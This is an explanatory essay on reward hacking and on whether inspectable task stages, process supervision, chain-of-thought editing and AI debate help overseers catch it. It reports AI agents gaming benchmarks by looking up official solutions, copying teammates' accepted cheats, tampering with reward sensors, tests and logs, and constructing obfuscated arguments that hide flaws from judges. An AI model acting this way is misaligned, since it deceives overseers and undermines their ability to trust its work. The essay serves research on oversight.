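# Reward hacking and splitting AI tasks into stages that can be inspected

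## Reward hacking and what the 2016 paper proposed

An AI system is reward hacking when it scores well on the measure used to train it without doing what its designer wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number after its actions (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which today is usually a neural network. Designers can rarely compute what they want, so they reward a proxy, which is something they can compute and hope will track their real aim. Reward hacking exploits the difference between the proxy and that aim.

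One proposed remedy for reward hacking is to build a system in stages instead of training a single model to go from raw input to final result. For example, one model might write a plan that people can read, judge and correct before a second model carries it out. Work on this idea regularly cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in which six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. These include avoiding reward hacking and scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising a system when thorough checks require too many resources to run often. The paper contains very little about stages, though, and its most developed passage on them is about oversight.

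### The robot that shuts its eyes

The paper's running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot that can successfully learn to maximize its reward without doing what its designers want. Suppose they reward it for an office free of messes. Because the robot sees the office only through a camera, its reward depends on how many messes the camera detects. It can therefore earn as much by switching off the camera as by cleaning, with far less effort. It can also cover the mess with an opaque sheet. If the designers reward the act of cleaning instead, the robot can make new messes to clean up.

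Amodei and colleagues describe a reward hack as a solution that "formally maximizes" the objective "but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". A shorter working definition is getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. A solution can surprise the designer without being a hack. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended but which helped to win the game. Any remedy for reward hacking has to distinguish loopholes from useful inventions like this one.

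Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Write P(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the proxy, and T(π) for what it can expect under the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to the owner, and a proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true rewards are 1 and 2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. Some omissions are therefore harmless, but finding out which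 ones requires a calculation.

In the general case, where the agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This standard is strict, because a pair counts as hackable if a reversal exists anywhere among the possible policies, even if training may never reach it. Still, the theorem is a good reason to look for protection beyond writing a better proxy.

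### Six sources

Amodei and colleagues argue that cases of reward hacking result from general causes, not just individual designers' mistakes, and they name six such causes.

The robot with its camera off illustrates the first, *partially observed goals*. The task concerns the state of the world, but the agent and its reward have access only to imperfect perceptions of it. In theory, some reward defined on perceptions and actions is always equivalent to the true one, but its dependencies are usually too long and complicated for anyone to use it. Language models now behave in a similar way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted a set of small grid-based test worlds into text. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step on a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the reward it could observe and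 3.4 on the hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered. The prompts did not state the goal, so part of that gap may exist because the model did not know the task. In another world, a boat race, telling a model its goal improved its result considerably, but the result was still far below the maximum.

The second source is *complicated systems*. The larger a program is, the more likely it is to have a bug, and the more likely it is that some available strategy reaches the reward through a bug. Players of Super Mario have shown that one can run arbitrary code from inside the game, which in principle includes code that raises the score. The third source is *abstract rewards*, which depend on a concept that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether the agent has met some conceptual goal. A neural network then has to learn the concept, but neural networks badly misjudge certain inputs,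 and an agent that searches widely enough may find inputs that the network overrates.

*Goodhart's law* is the economists' observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For example, a designer might notice that a cleaning robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain, so bleach use would no longer track cleaning. *Feedback loops* are a special case. An advertising system that prints popular advertisements in larger type gives them more clicks, which makes them more popular still. Eventually a brief burst of interest becomes permanent dominance, and clicks no longer measure usefulness.

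The sixth source is *environmental embedding*. A physical device has to compute the reward, although textbooks treat the reward as something the environment provides. An agent with enough freedom of action could interfere with that device. For example, a program that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to deceive or coerce that person. Such interference is usually called wireheading, and Amodei and colleagues thought it particularly hard to prevent.

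Leike and colleagues later drew a simpler distinction between reward gaming, which exploits an error in the reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. A more accurate reward function can in principle prevent gaming, but preventing tampering requires secure software and hardware, however accurate the reward function is.

### Ten remedies

Against these causes the 2016 paper offers ten suggestions, which its authors call preliminary. For most of them they also name a weakness.

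| Remedy | How it would work | Weakness the authors name |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions | The reward function becomes an agent that hunts for behaviour the trained system rates highly and a human rates low | The checking agent must be the more powerful of the two |
| Model lookahead | The agent is scored on the future it plans for, so a plan to overwrite the reward costs it reward now | None |
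| Adversarial blinding | Training keeps the agent ignorant of how its reward arises | None |
| Careful engineering | Verification, testing and isolation of the reward signal remove bugs | Some bugs will survive |
| Reward capping | A ceiling makes extreme strategies pointless | It does not stop the robot from shutting its eyes |
| Counterexample resistance | Training on misleading inputs hardens a learned reward | It covers only some kinds of hack |
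| Multiple rewards | Several proxies, averaged or taken at their minimum, are harder to fool than one | One bad behaviour may fool them all |
| Reward pretraining | Designers fix the reward before the agent acts, out of its reach | The reward can no longer improve |
| Variable indifference | The agent optimises some variables and has no incentive to alter others | Designers must pick out the right variables |
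| Trip wires | Designers plant a weakness, watch it, and stop the agent if it takes the bait | A capable agent may recognise the trap |

### The passages closest to stages

The 2016 paper's ten proposals do not include splitting a task into stages that people can inspect, though two of them contain remarks that hint at the idea.

Amodei and colleagues add, in discussing adversarial reward functions, that a system might have several pieces, trained on different objectives, that check each other. This separates the worker from the checker but does not divide the work itself, and such a checker might look only at the finished office. They also recommend, under careful engineering, formal verification or practical testing of parts of a system, and speculate about a highly reliable "core" agent that could ensure reasonable behaviour from the rest. These parts differ in how far they can be trusted.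 The paper does not say whether any part would pass on a result that a person could read, or how the core would control the other parts.

The paper's next section, on scalable oversight, comes closest to proposing that a task be divided. Ideally, the designers of the cleaning robot would reward it according to how happy the user would be after examining the office for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the designers rely on a signal that is quick to measure, such as visible dirt on the floor. This makes reward hacking worse, because thorough oversight might have caught the hack. Most of the section concerns semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward only occasionally and has to learn which of the quicker signals predict it. The section then presents hierarchical reinforcement learning as one of two further approaches.

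In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent takes a small number of abstract actions, each covering a long stretch of time or a large area. It delegates each action to a sub-agent and gives the sub-agent an artificial reward for completing it correctly. The sub-agent may delegate to sub-sub-agents, down to a lowest level that acts directly on the world. The top-level agent may be able to learn from very infrequent rewards because it does not have to learn the details of the work. The sub-agents get frequent rewards because the level above generates them. A human overseer would then need to evaluate only the few decisions at the top, and could do so carefully. Amodei and colleagues considered this approach "particularly promising", although the experiments they suggested in that section of the paper all concern the semi-supervised method.

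The argument relates to reward hacking only indirectly. A hierarchy reduces how often the true reward is needed, which makes careful oversight practical, and careful oversight makes hacks at the top easier to catch. The argument doesn't require a person to read what passes between the levels. It would hold even if the instructions were lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human.

In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues warn that sub-agents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may fail to serve the human's. They call the analogy intriguing but do not develop it. It matters because the artificial reward is itself a proxy. If the top-level agent asks for a clear desk and gives a reward when the camera shows one, a sub-agent can sweep everything on the desk into a drawer. Each act of delegation creates another gap between what one level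 wants and what it rewards, so a hierarchy can create more opportunities for reward hacking even as it eases the burden on the human at the top.

### How the paper became a reference for decomposition

Later authors cite the paper mainly for the problem. Their solution, decomposition, has other origins, and the two came together over several years.

Two of the 2016 paper's six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, later wrote *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) with Buck Shlegeris. They cite the 2016 paper for the observation that optimising hard for a proxy can produce pathological behaviour, and they propose a training method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly, and the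 cycle repeats with harder questions. The three tested the method on five toy problems, with a fixed algorithm in place of the person. The method does not yield a system with stages to inspect, because the decomposition is used only to produce training data and is "discarded" once training ends. They expect that the finished model may solve the task in a completely different way.

Leike and colleagues cite the paper for reward hacking too, and they divide the evaluation into parts. To train a model that writes fantasy novels, they would train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on the characters, so that a person could judge the novel without reading all of it. They insist that the evaluation cover every aspect of the novel, since the model may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one round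 of training to the next.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) keep the stages in the finished system in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model summarises short passages of a book, then summarises those summaries, and repeats this until it has a summary of the whole book. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can often trace it back through the earlier summaries to the original text, which the authors count among the advantages over end-to-end training. They cite the 2016 paper for the danger of proxies and for the term "scalable oversight". They credit the method to the two 2018 papers and to earlier work on task decomposition from the early 1990s.

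The association later became a classification. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) lists task decomposition as a branch of scalable oversight that includes even process supervision, which means giving feedback on the steps of a solution. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) states the principle that overseeing a hard problem can be reduced to supervising solutions to its parts and combining them. Some papers use the 2016 paper even less. *The Horcrux* (Sahoo and Junkin, 2025), which tests a system made of a planner, a coordinator and executors, cites it only for the term "reward hacking".

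The 2016 paper is a good source for the claims that proxies fail when optimized hard and that people cannot check everything. It does not provide evidence that readable stages help with either problem, and was not intended to.

### Reward hacking in 2026

The systems that now hack their rewards are mostly language models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap for a prompt x and an output y as

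Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where r\* is the true objective and r̃ the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when training systematically shifts a model towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r\*. In the common method of training on human preferences, r̃ comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will like, and length or a confident tone can push its score up. Companies also train on automatic checks, such as running a program's tests. Those look harder to fool, but they usually cover only the end result. A guessed answer with invented reasoning earns as much as an honest derivation.

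The survey sorts hacks into four levels, which its authors expect models to climb as they become more capable. A model may exaggerate surface features such as length or flattery, take shortcuts that only resemble reasoning, exploit the biases of its human or automated judges, or alter the tests, tools and logs used to judge it. The authors attribute the persistence of the problem to three causes: rewards reduce complicated human aims to a single number, training searches hard for gaps between that number and the aims, and models and their evaluators adapt to each other in ways that preserve shared blind spots. They present this as a hypothesis, and it organises the known cases better than it predicts new ones.

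*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, September 2026) examines how often current models hack rewards. It reports an audit of 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed a task from one of five benchmarks. Language-model judges read the record of each run and called a pass a violation only if they found a concrete way around the task, evidence that the agent took it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. The runs were evaluations, with the benchmark's automatic grading as the proxy.

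On SWEBench Pro, which asks agents to solve problems in real software projects, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 committed violations on 24% of the tasks compared, and its later Fable 5 did so on 73%. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies' rates then fell, to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero on 96 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Rates on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, stayed between zero and 13%. The most common violation was looking up the official solution in the project's version history.

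Luo and colleagues do not conclude that better alignment caused the fall. Access to version histories and the internet differed between sets of runs, so some of the newest models may have had less opportunity to cheat. The newest models also passed fewer tasks. Fable 5.1 had 13 fewer passes than Fable 5, and 12 of those had been violations. But this explains little of the drop, because the violation rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

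Other recent experiments produced more worrying results. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges found reward hacking in 57% of the submitted solutions they assessed. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only six percentage points. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models and told agents that any work passing the visible tests would count. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Both studies deliberately tempted the models to cheat, so the rates do not carry over to everyday use. However, one of Vaid's results is relevant to any system that divides work among models that read one another's output. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated, and when an AI reviewer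 had rejected the cheat, 34% still did.

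## What makes a stage separate, readable and controllable

In its simplest form, a staged system is a chain of functions. If x is the input and y the final output,

y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))).

In a system that answers questions using the web, f₁ might turn the question x into search queries z₁, f₂ might turn the search results into relevant extracts z₂, and f₃ might write the answer y from those extracts. Each function is a stage, and z₁ and z₂ are intermediate results.

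Almost any neural network fits this formula, so fitting it is little evidence that a system's stages can be inspected. A network computes in layers, each taking its input from the one before, so one could call the first ten layers f₁, the next ten f₂ and the rest f₃. These stages would pass along long lists of numbers that nobody could check. The formula does guarantee that f₃ gets information about the question only through z₂. Many systems that people call staged lack even that guarantee, because their last stage also receives the original question.

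### Four properties

The case for stages relies on four properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

A system has *distinct parts* if each stage has its own job and a clear boundary, so that a developer can test or replace one stage without changing the others. The parts may be different networks, or separate calls to one network with different instructions and inputs.

Intermediate results are *readable* if a person can understand them and judge whether they are right. People can usually do this with search queries but not with the numbers inside a network.

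*Local training* concerns how a stage learns. Write θ₁ for the adjustable numbers inside f₁, L for the error of the final answer, and L₁ for a measure of how bad the search queries are as search queries. End-to-end training adjusts θ₁ to reduce

L(f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))),

while local training adjusts it to reduce

L₁(f₁(x)).

End-to-end training reinforces any query that leads the later stages to a better-scoring answer, whatever the reason. Local training does not depend on what the later stages do.

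Finally, a system offers *control* if a person can change an intermediate result and the output changes accordingly. Suppose an overseer replaces the extracts z₂ with a corrected set z₂\*. The overseer has control at that point if the system then gives the answer that z₂\* supports.

### Ought's spectrum

In 2022 Ought, the organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit, published a post called *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, which placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end are outcome-based systems, which designers optimise end to end and supervise by their final results. At the other are process-based systems, which follow a breakdown of the task that people can understand, and whose reasoning steps people supervise directly. Ought described three versions of a question-answering system:

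- In the outcome-based version, a neural network learns to map questions to answers. If it looks up documents, the same end-to-end training shapes the lookup.
- In the process-based version, separate networks learn to turn questions into web searches, search results into relevant extracts, and long answers into short ones. Each learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own task.
- The version in between has the same steps, but it does not imitate human searches. It learns whatever search strategies lead to highly rated final answers.

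Outcome supervision, unlike process supervision, gives feedback only on the final result. The process-based and in-between versions might produce equally readable queries, but they learn from different judgements. The process-based version treats a query as good if it resembles what a careful person would search for, while the in-between version treats it as good if the final answer pleases the raters, even if the query achieves this by turning up one-sided sources.

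Process supervision does not guarantee local training. Suppose a person gives the three steps of an answer rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so it credits the first step with r₁ + r₂ + r₃, and the query writer, which carries out that step, is still rewarded for anything that makes the later steps look good. Local training would credit the first step with r₁ alone.

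Ought expected most real systems to fall between purely process-based and purely outcome-based. It pointed out that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets the weights in each layer to whatever makes the whole network work. So even in the process-based version, people can read what passes between the networks but not what happens inside them.

### Five systems compared

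A single spectrum cannot show which of the four properties a system has. The table applies them to five kinds of system.

| System | Distinct parts | Readable intermediate results | Local training | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, which plays board and video games | Yes | No | No | No practical way for a person to write an edit |
| Neural module networks that learn from final answers | Yes | In form, but often wrong | No | Untested |
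| WebGPT, which answers questions from the web | One model, separate steps | Yes | Partly | Untested |
| A language model's written chain of thought | No | Yes | Usually not | Unreliable |
| A literature review pipeline with separately judged steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that is built from three functions. The representation function turns the board or screen into a set of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and a possible move. The prediction function estimates which moves are promising and how well the game will go. MuZero plans by applying the dynamics function repeatedly to imagined moves.

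A single training objective adjusts all three functions together, and it measures only how accurately they predict moves, values and rewards. The hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", so it can be anything that helps those predictions. The "dynamics" function may therefore not have learned the rules of the game, though its name suggests that it has.

Experiments can test whether the dynamics function resembles the game anyway. For *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero models on five games with an added decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, the pictures matched the real boards well for the first few imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. The pictures were less accurate for the Atari games, and the one of Breakout lacked the ball. These results may overstate how well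 standard MuZero's hidden states represent the game, because the researchers also trained the hidden states to be decodable. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that the learned model judged a way of playing less accurately the more it differed from the play that had supplied the training data. The dynamics function does learn something about how games unfold, but an auditor can't judge how much from its name.

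Neural module networks pose a harder problem, because their intermediate results look readable. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, such a network runs a small program that finds the dogs, filters for the black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. The find and filter modules mark objects in the picture, so a person can see what they picked. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) compared these choices with human annotations on 536 examples. A network trained only on final true-or-false answers was right 71.2% of the time, but its modules scored 0.11 for agreement with the annotations, out of a possible 0.89. In one example, the find module missed a dog because it was doing part of the filtering.

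The researchers then made three changes. They removed the counting module's direct access to the picture, gave each module only the words meant for it, and trained the find and filter modules on their own tasks beforehand. Agreement rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell to 68.7%. Naming and separating the modules was therefore not enough to make them perform their intended tasks, and training some of them individually helped. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, found a similar weakness in modules that work side by side. After end-to-end training on artificial tasks, the modules often failed to specialise, and in one case a module went unused while another handled two rules.

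### Readable queries, rewarded answers

Ought named WebGPT, an OpenAI system, as an example of its in-between version. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model that searches the web by issuing text commands, quotes passages from the pages it visits, and then writes an answer from the question and the quotes. People can inspect every query, but the human raters compared only finished answers, along with their references, and nobody scored the queries.

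The training was more mixed than Ought's description suggests. The model first learned to write queries by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser. The best version then produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a second model, trained on the human comparisons, rated highest. This step selects among browsing sessions but does not change how the model writes queries. Another version was trained by reinforcement learning on the rating of the final answer, which did change how it writes them. Raters preferred the reinforcement learning version to the purely imitative model 58% of the time, and preferred the version that chose among 64 answers to the imitative model 68% of the time.

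In both versions, the final rating influences which sources reach the reader. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. Being able to read the quotes is limited protection against this, because someone who checks them will find that each is genuine but won't notice a slanted selection without knowing what else the model could have quoted.

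### Editing a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. It is readable, but the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, and it has access to the question throughout. The model may reach its answer in some other way and still write plausible reasoning.

One way to test whether a model's reasoning controls its output is to edit the reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using problems that all nine reasoning models tested could solve, including 600 in mathematics. They interrupted the reasoning at five points and altered it, for example by inserting a false mathematical statement, then had the model continue from each altered version eight times. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in the majority of attempts.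 This helps accuracy, but it means an overseer cannot rely on editing a step to change the output.

These recoveries do not prove that the models don't use their written reasoning. The models often recovered by writing expressions of doubt such as "wait", and some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. A model may also ignore an edit simply because the new text doesn't fit the rest. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested edits in scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail. Handwritten edits to the model's reasoning had little effect, while replacement sentences sampled from the model itself had much larger effects.

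*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) presents a cleaner test, using tasks in which a fixed rule derives the answer from the intermediate result. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist of true-or-false items, each worth some points, and the mark is the total. A model is self-consistent if its answer equals C(m), the answer that its checklist m implies. To pass the stricter test, it must also answer C(m\*) after the researchers change the checklist to m\*.

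They ran 12 open models on four tasks. On three of the tasks, the average pass rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on the stricter test than on self-consistency. The largest drop came from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, when it predicted the output of short computer programs. It was self-consistent in 74% of cases but passed the stricter test in only 16%, probably because a capable model can work out the answer from the program itself, without the edited steps. On the chemistry task, where the mark depends on the checklist, the strongest models had smaller gaps. The models are no longer among the best, and the researchers switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

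Edits that introduced an error changed the answer more reliably than edits that corrected one. This is a problem for oversight, because overseers mostly want to make corrections.

These models compute f₃(z₂, x) instead of f₃(z₂), so they can use the input x to get around the edit. When Somov and colleagues had the model pass its checklist to an external tool that computed the answer, most of the problem disappeared. Stronger instructions helped only a little, while further training to follow edited checklists helped substantially. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) recommends a similar separation for written reasoning, in which a second model call receives the reasoning but lacks the information needed to solve the task directly. Concept bottleneck models rely on the same principle, first predicting concepts that people have named and then computing the answer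 from those.

A stage can also be controllable without being readable. Some models reason in lists of numbers instead of words. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), one kind of edit to these numbers flipped the final answer in 21.5% of cases.

### A pipeline with all four properties

Ought's example of a good process is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study is relevant, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The reviewer then discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. A person can judge each step without knowing whether the supplements work.

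Reppert and colleagues, who worked at Ought, built and tested parts of such a pipeline. One task was to report how well the participants in a medical trial had kept to their treatment. A selection stage picked the most relevant paragraph of the paper, and an answering stage wrote the answer from it. The first version was right 53% of the time. In 51 cases it wrongly reported that the paper did not mention this, and the developers could see from the records that in all 51 the selection stage had picked a paragraph without the information. When they supplied perfect selections and left the answering stage unchanged, accuracy rose to 77%. They also trained a classifier on the selection task alone, which raised its accuracy on that task from 72% to 94%.

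The developers always had the correct answers to compare with, which overseers of harder tasks will often lack. They also judged their revisions by the accuracy of the final answer, so the final result still influenced how they designed each stage.

### Preventing, detecting and correcting a hack

These are separate aims, and they depend on different properties.

Preventing a hack means ensuring that training doesn't reward it, which depends mainly on local training. A query writer that isn't rewarded for the final rating has no incentive to find sources that merely please the raters. Distinct parts can also help if their boundaries keep a stage from reaching what it might exploit, such as the tests that will judge the result. But a stage can still game its own local score, as when a sub-agent clears a desk by sweeping everything into a drawer.

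To detect a hack, an overseer needs readable intermediate results and has to read them. Those results must also be the ones the model used to produce its output. If the model reached its answer some other way, the overseer can approve every line of the reasoning it shows and still miss the hack.

An overseer needs control to correct a single answer, so that repairing an extract or a checklist also repairs what follows from it. Correcting the system requires distinct parts, so that developers can retrain or replace the faulty stage. End-to-end training can make this difficult, because later stages may have adapted to the faulty stage's errors and may do worse once it works properly. An overseer who can read the intermediate results but cannot change the answer by editing them can still reject the output. This prevents harm on that occasion, but the system may repeat the hack.

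## The argument for stages, premise by premise

Ought's case for building systems in stages amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Reward hacks arise when training optimises hard for a flawed measure of the final result.
2. The task divides into steps that an overseer can judge.
3. Developers can train each step on that judgement alone.
4. If every step is sound, the whole is sound.

If all four premises are true, no part of the system learns to exploit the flawed final measure, and the system still does its job. Splitting the task into stages would then give it fewer opportunities for reward hacking.

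Premise 1 is the least disputed. The strength of the optimisation matters because a system has to find a loophole before it can exploit it. If one attempt in 10,000 finds the loophole, a training run of 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a run of 100,000 attempts is almost certain to. Training then makes similar attempts more common. Ought concludes that if compromising sensors or corrupting institutions is the easier way to a high score, AI systems will eventually do it. Ought instead proposes trusting a system for the reasons that engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope. They had no record of similar telescopes to learn from, but they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

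However, premise 1 also applies to a measure of a single step. If an overseer's judgement of search queries has a flaw, hard optimisation will tend to exploit that too. Any reason to think that judging steps is safer than judging results must therefore come from the other premises.

### Judging one step at a time

Factored cognition, a research programme on splitting intellectual work into small pieces, depends on the idea that a complicated task divides into steps an overseer can judge. Its researchers hope that someone who knows little about the rest of the task can still do or check one piece of it.

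Ought (2020) tested this with people instead of AI systems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was either true or false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations meant to rebut it. Judges saw each step without the rest of the argument. They estimated either how likely the main claim was if its subclaims were true, or how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. An argument passed only if every step passed.

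Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. When they judged arguments with two levels and about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought had chosen the passing mark afterwards, to keep false acceptances rare. With another plausible mark, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The choice of mark made so much difference because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

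Some errors arose because a step can't always be judged without its context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could convey it. Some true claims failed for the same reason. For example, a critic may spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film innovative without ever calling it innovative.

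The rule that every step must pass also causes some sound arguments to fail. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, a sound argument with five steps passes only 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Ought called the experiment exploratory and expected larger arguments and better instructions to improve the results. The experiment is modest evidence that people can catch some bad arguments by judging isolated steps, at least when nobody has designed the steps to resist checking.

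### Flaws that nobody can locate

Researchers studying AI debate found a harder problem. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person decides who wins. One debater divides its argument into subclaims, the opponent attacks one, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the person to judge. The person can then oversee a very large argument by following a single path through it, as long as the opponent knows which subclaim to attack at each step.

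Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often fails. In tests with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, which has many steps, a few of them wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that every step has a small chance of being wrong.

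A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick mathematical test proves that it is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any prime factors picks a number X of a suitable size and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number.

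Elementary logic provides a more general recipe. Let F be the false statement that the debater wants to prove, and let A be any statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater makes two claims:

- A implies F.
- If A implies F, then F is true.

Together these two claims prove F, and exactly one of them is wrong. If A is true, the first is wrong, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If A is false, the first holds, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything, so the second is wrong. The debater can defend each claim the same way, with a new statement in place of A. A true claim splits into two true claims, while a false one splits into one true and one false. After ten rounds the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. An overseer who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

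Rejecting every argument of this kind would be safe, but it would also rule out honest arguments that are long and depend on every step. A judge who samples steps will find no errors in an honest argument and will almost never find one in an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments that looked like honest ones for all the physics questions they were studying. They accept that the dishonest argument in the RSA example is easier to recognise, because it is of a conspicuously different kind.

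How much this threatens a staged system depends partly on who chooses the stages. If a developer fixes five stages in advance and people check all five, there are few places where a flaw could go unnoticed. But Ought suggests that a system could divide tasks itself as they arise, which would let the approach cover more kinds of work. Training such a system on overseers' approval could favour divisions whose flaws the overseers can't locate, even if nobody intended this.

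Barnes and Christiano also doubt that all expert knowledge can be broken into steps. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step, because the confidence comes from experience rather than from a chain of simpler principles. The same may be true of a model that has learned from a great deal of data.

The problem was still open five years later. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might not reach the same result as a full examination. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes finding a way around them as an active area of research.

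### Replies from research on debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person could judge, but this gives up most of the savings that debate offered. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the need to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim, repeating until a person judges the last claim. The prover earns a reward only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

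Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to one. The reviewer would lose in the older form of debate, but in the new one can give a somewhat low probability to each claim that a part works. The programmer doesn't know where the bugs are either, so can't identify a probability that is clearly wrong.

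The drawback is that an estimator can defeat some true arguments in the same way, by casting a little doubt on every step. Honest provers therefore need arguments that can survive a little doubt, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define as stability. Suppose that each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The division is ρ-stable if, whatever ε is and however the errors coincide,

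probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε.

A small ρ means that the conclusion is robust. Suppose that a conclusion depends on what the majority of studies found, and that two-thirds of the studies support it. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4. By contrast, ρ = 50 for an argument with 50 steps that fails if any one of them is wrong. A 1% chance of error at each step can then add up to a 50% chance of a wrong conclusion. (The original definition of stability contained an error that affected the main theorem, which a version dated July 2026 corrects.)

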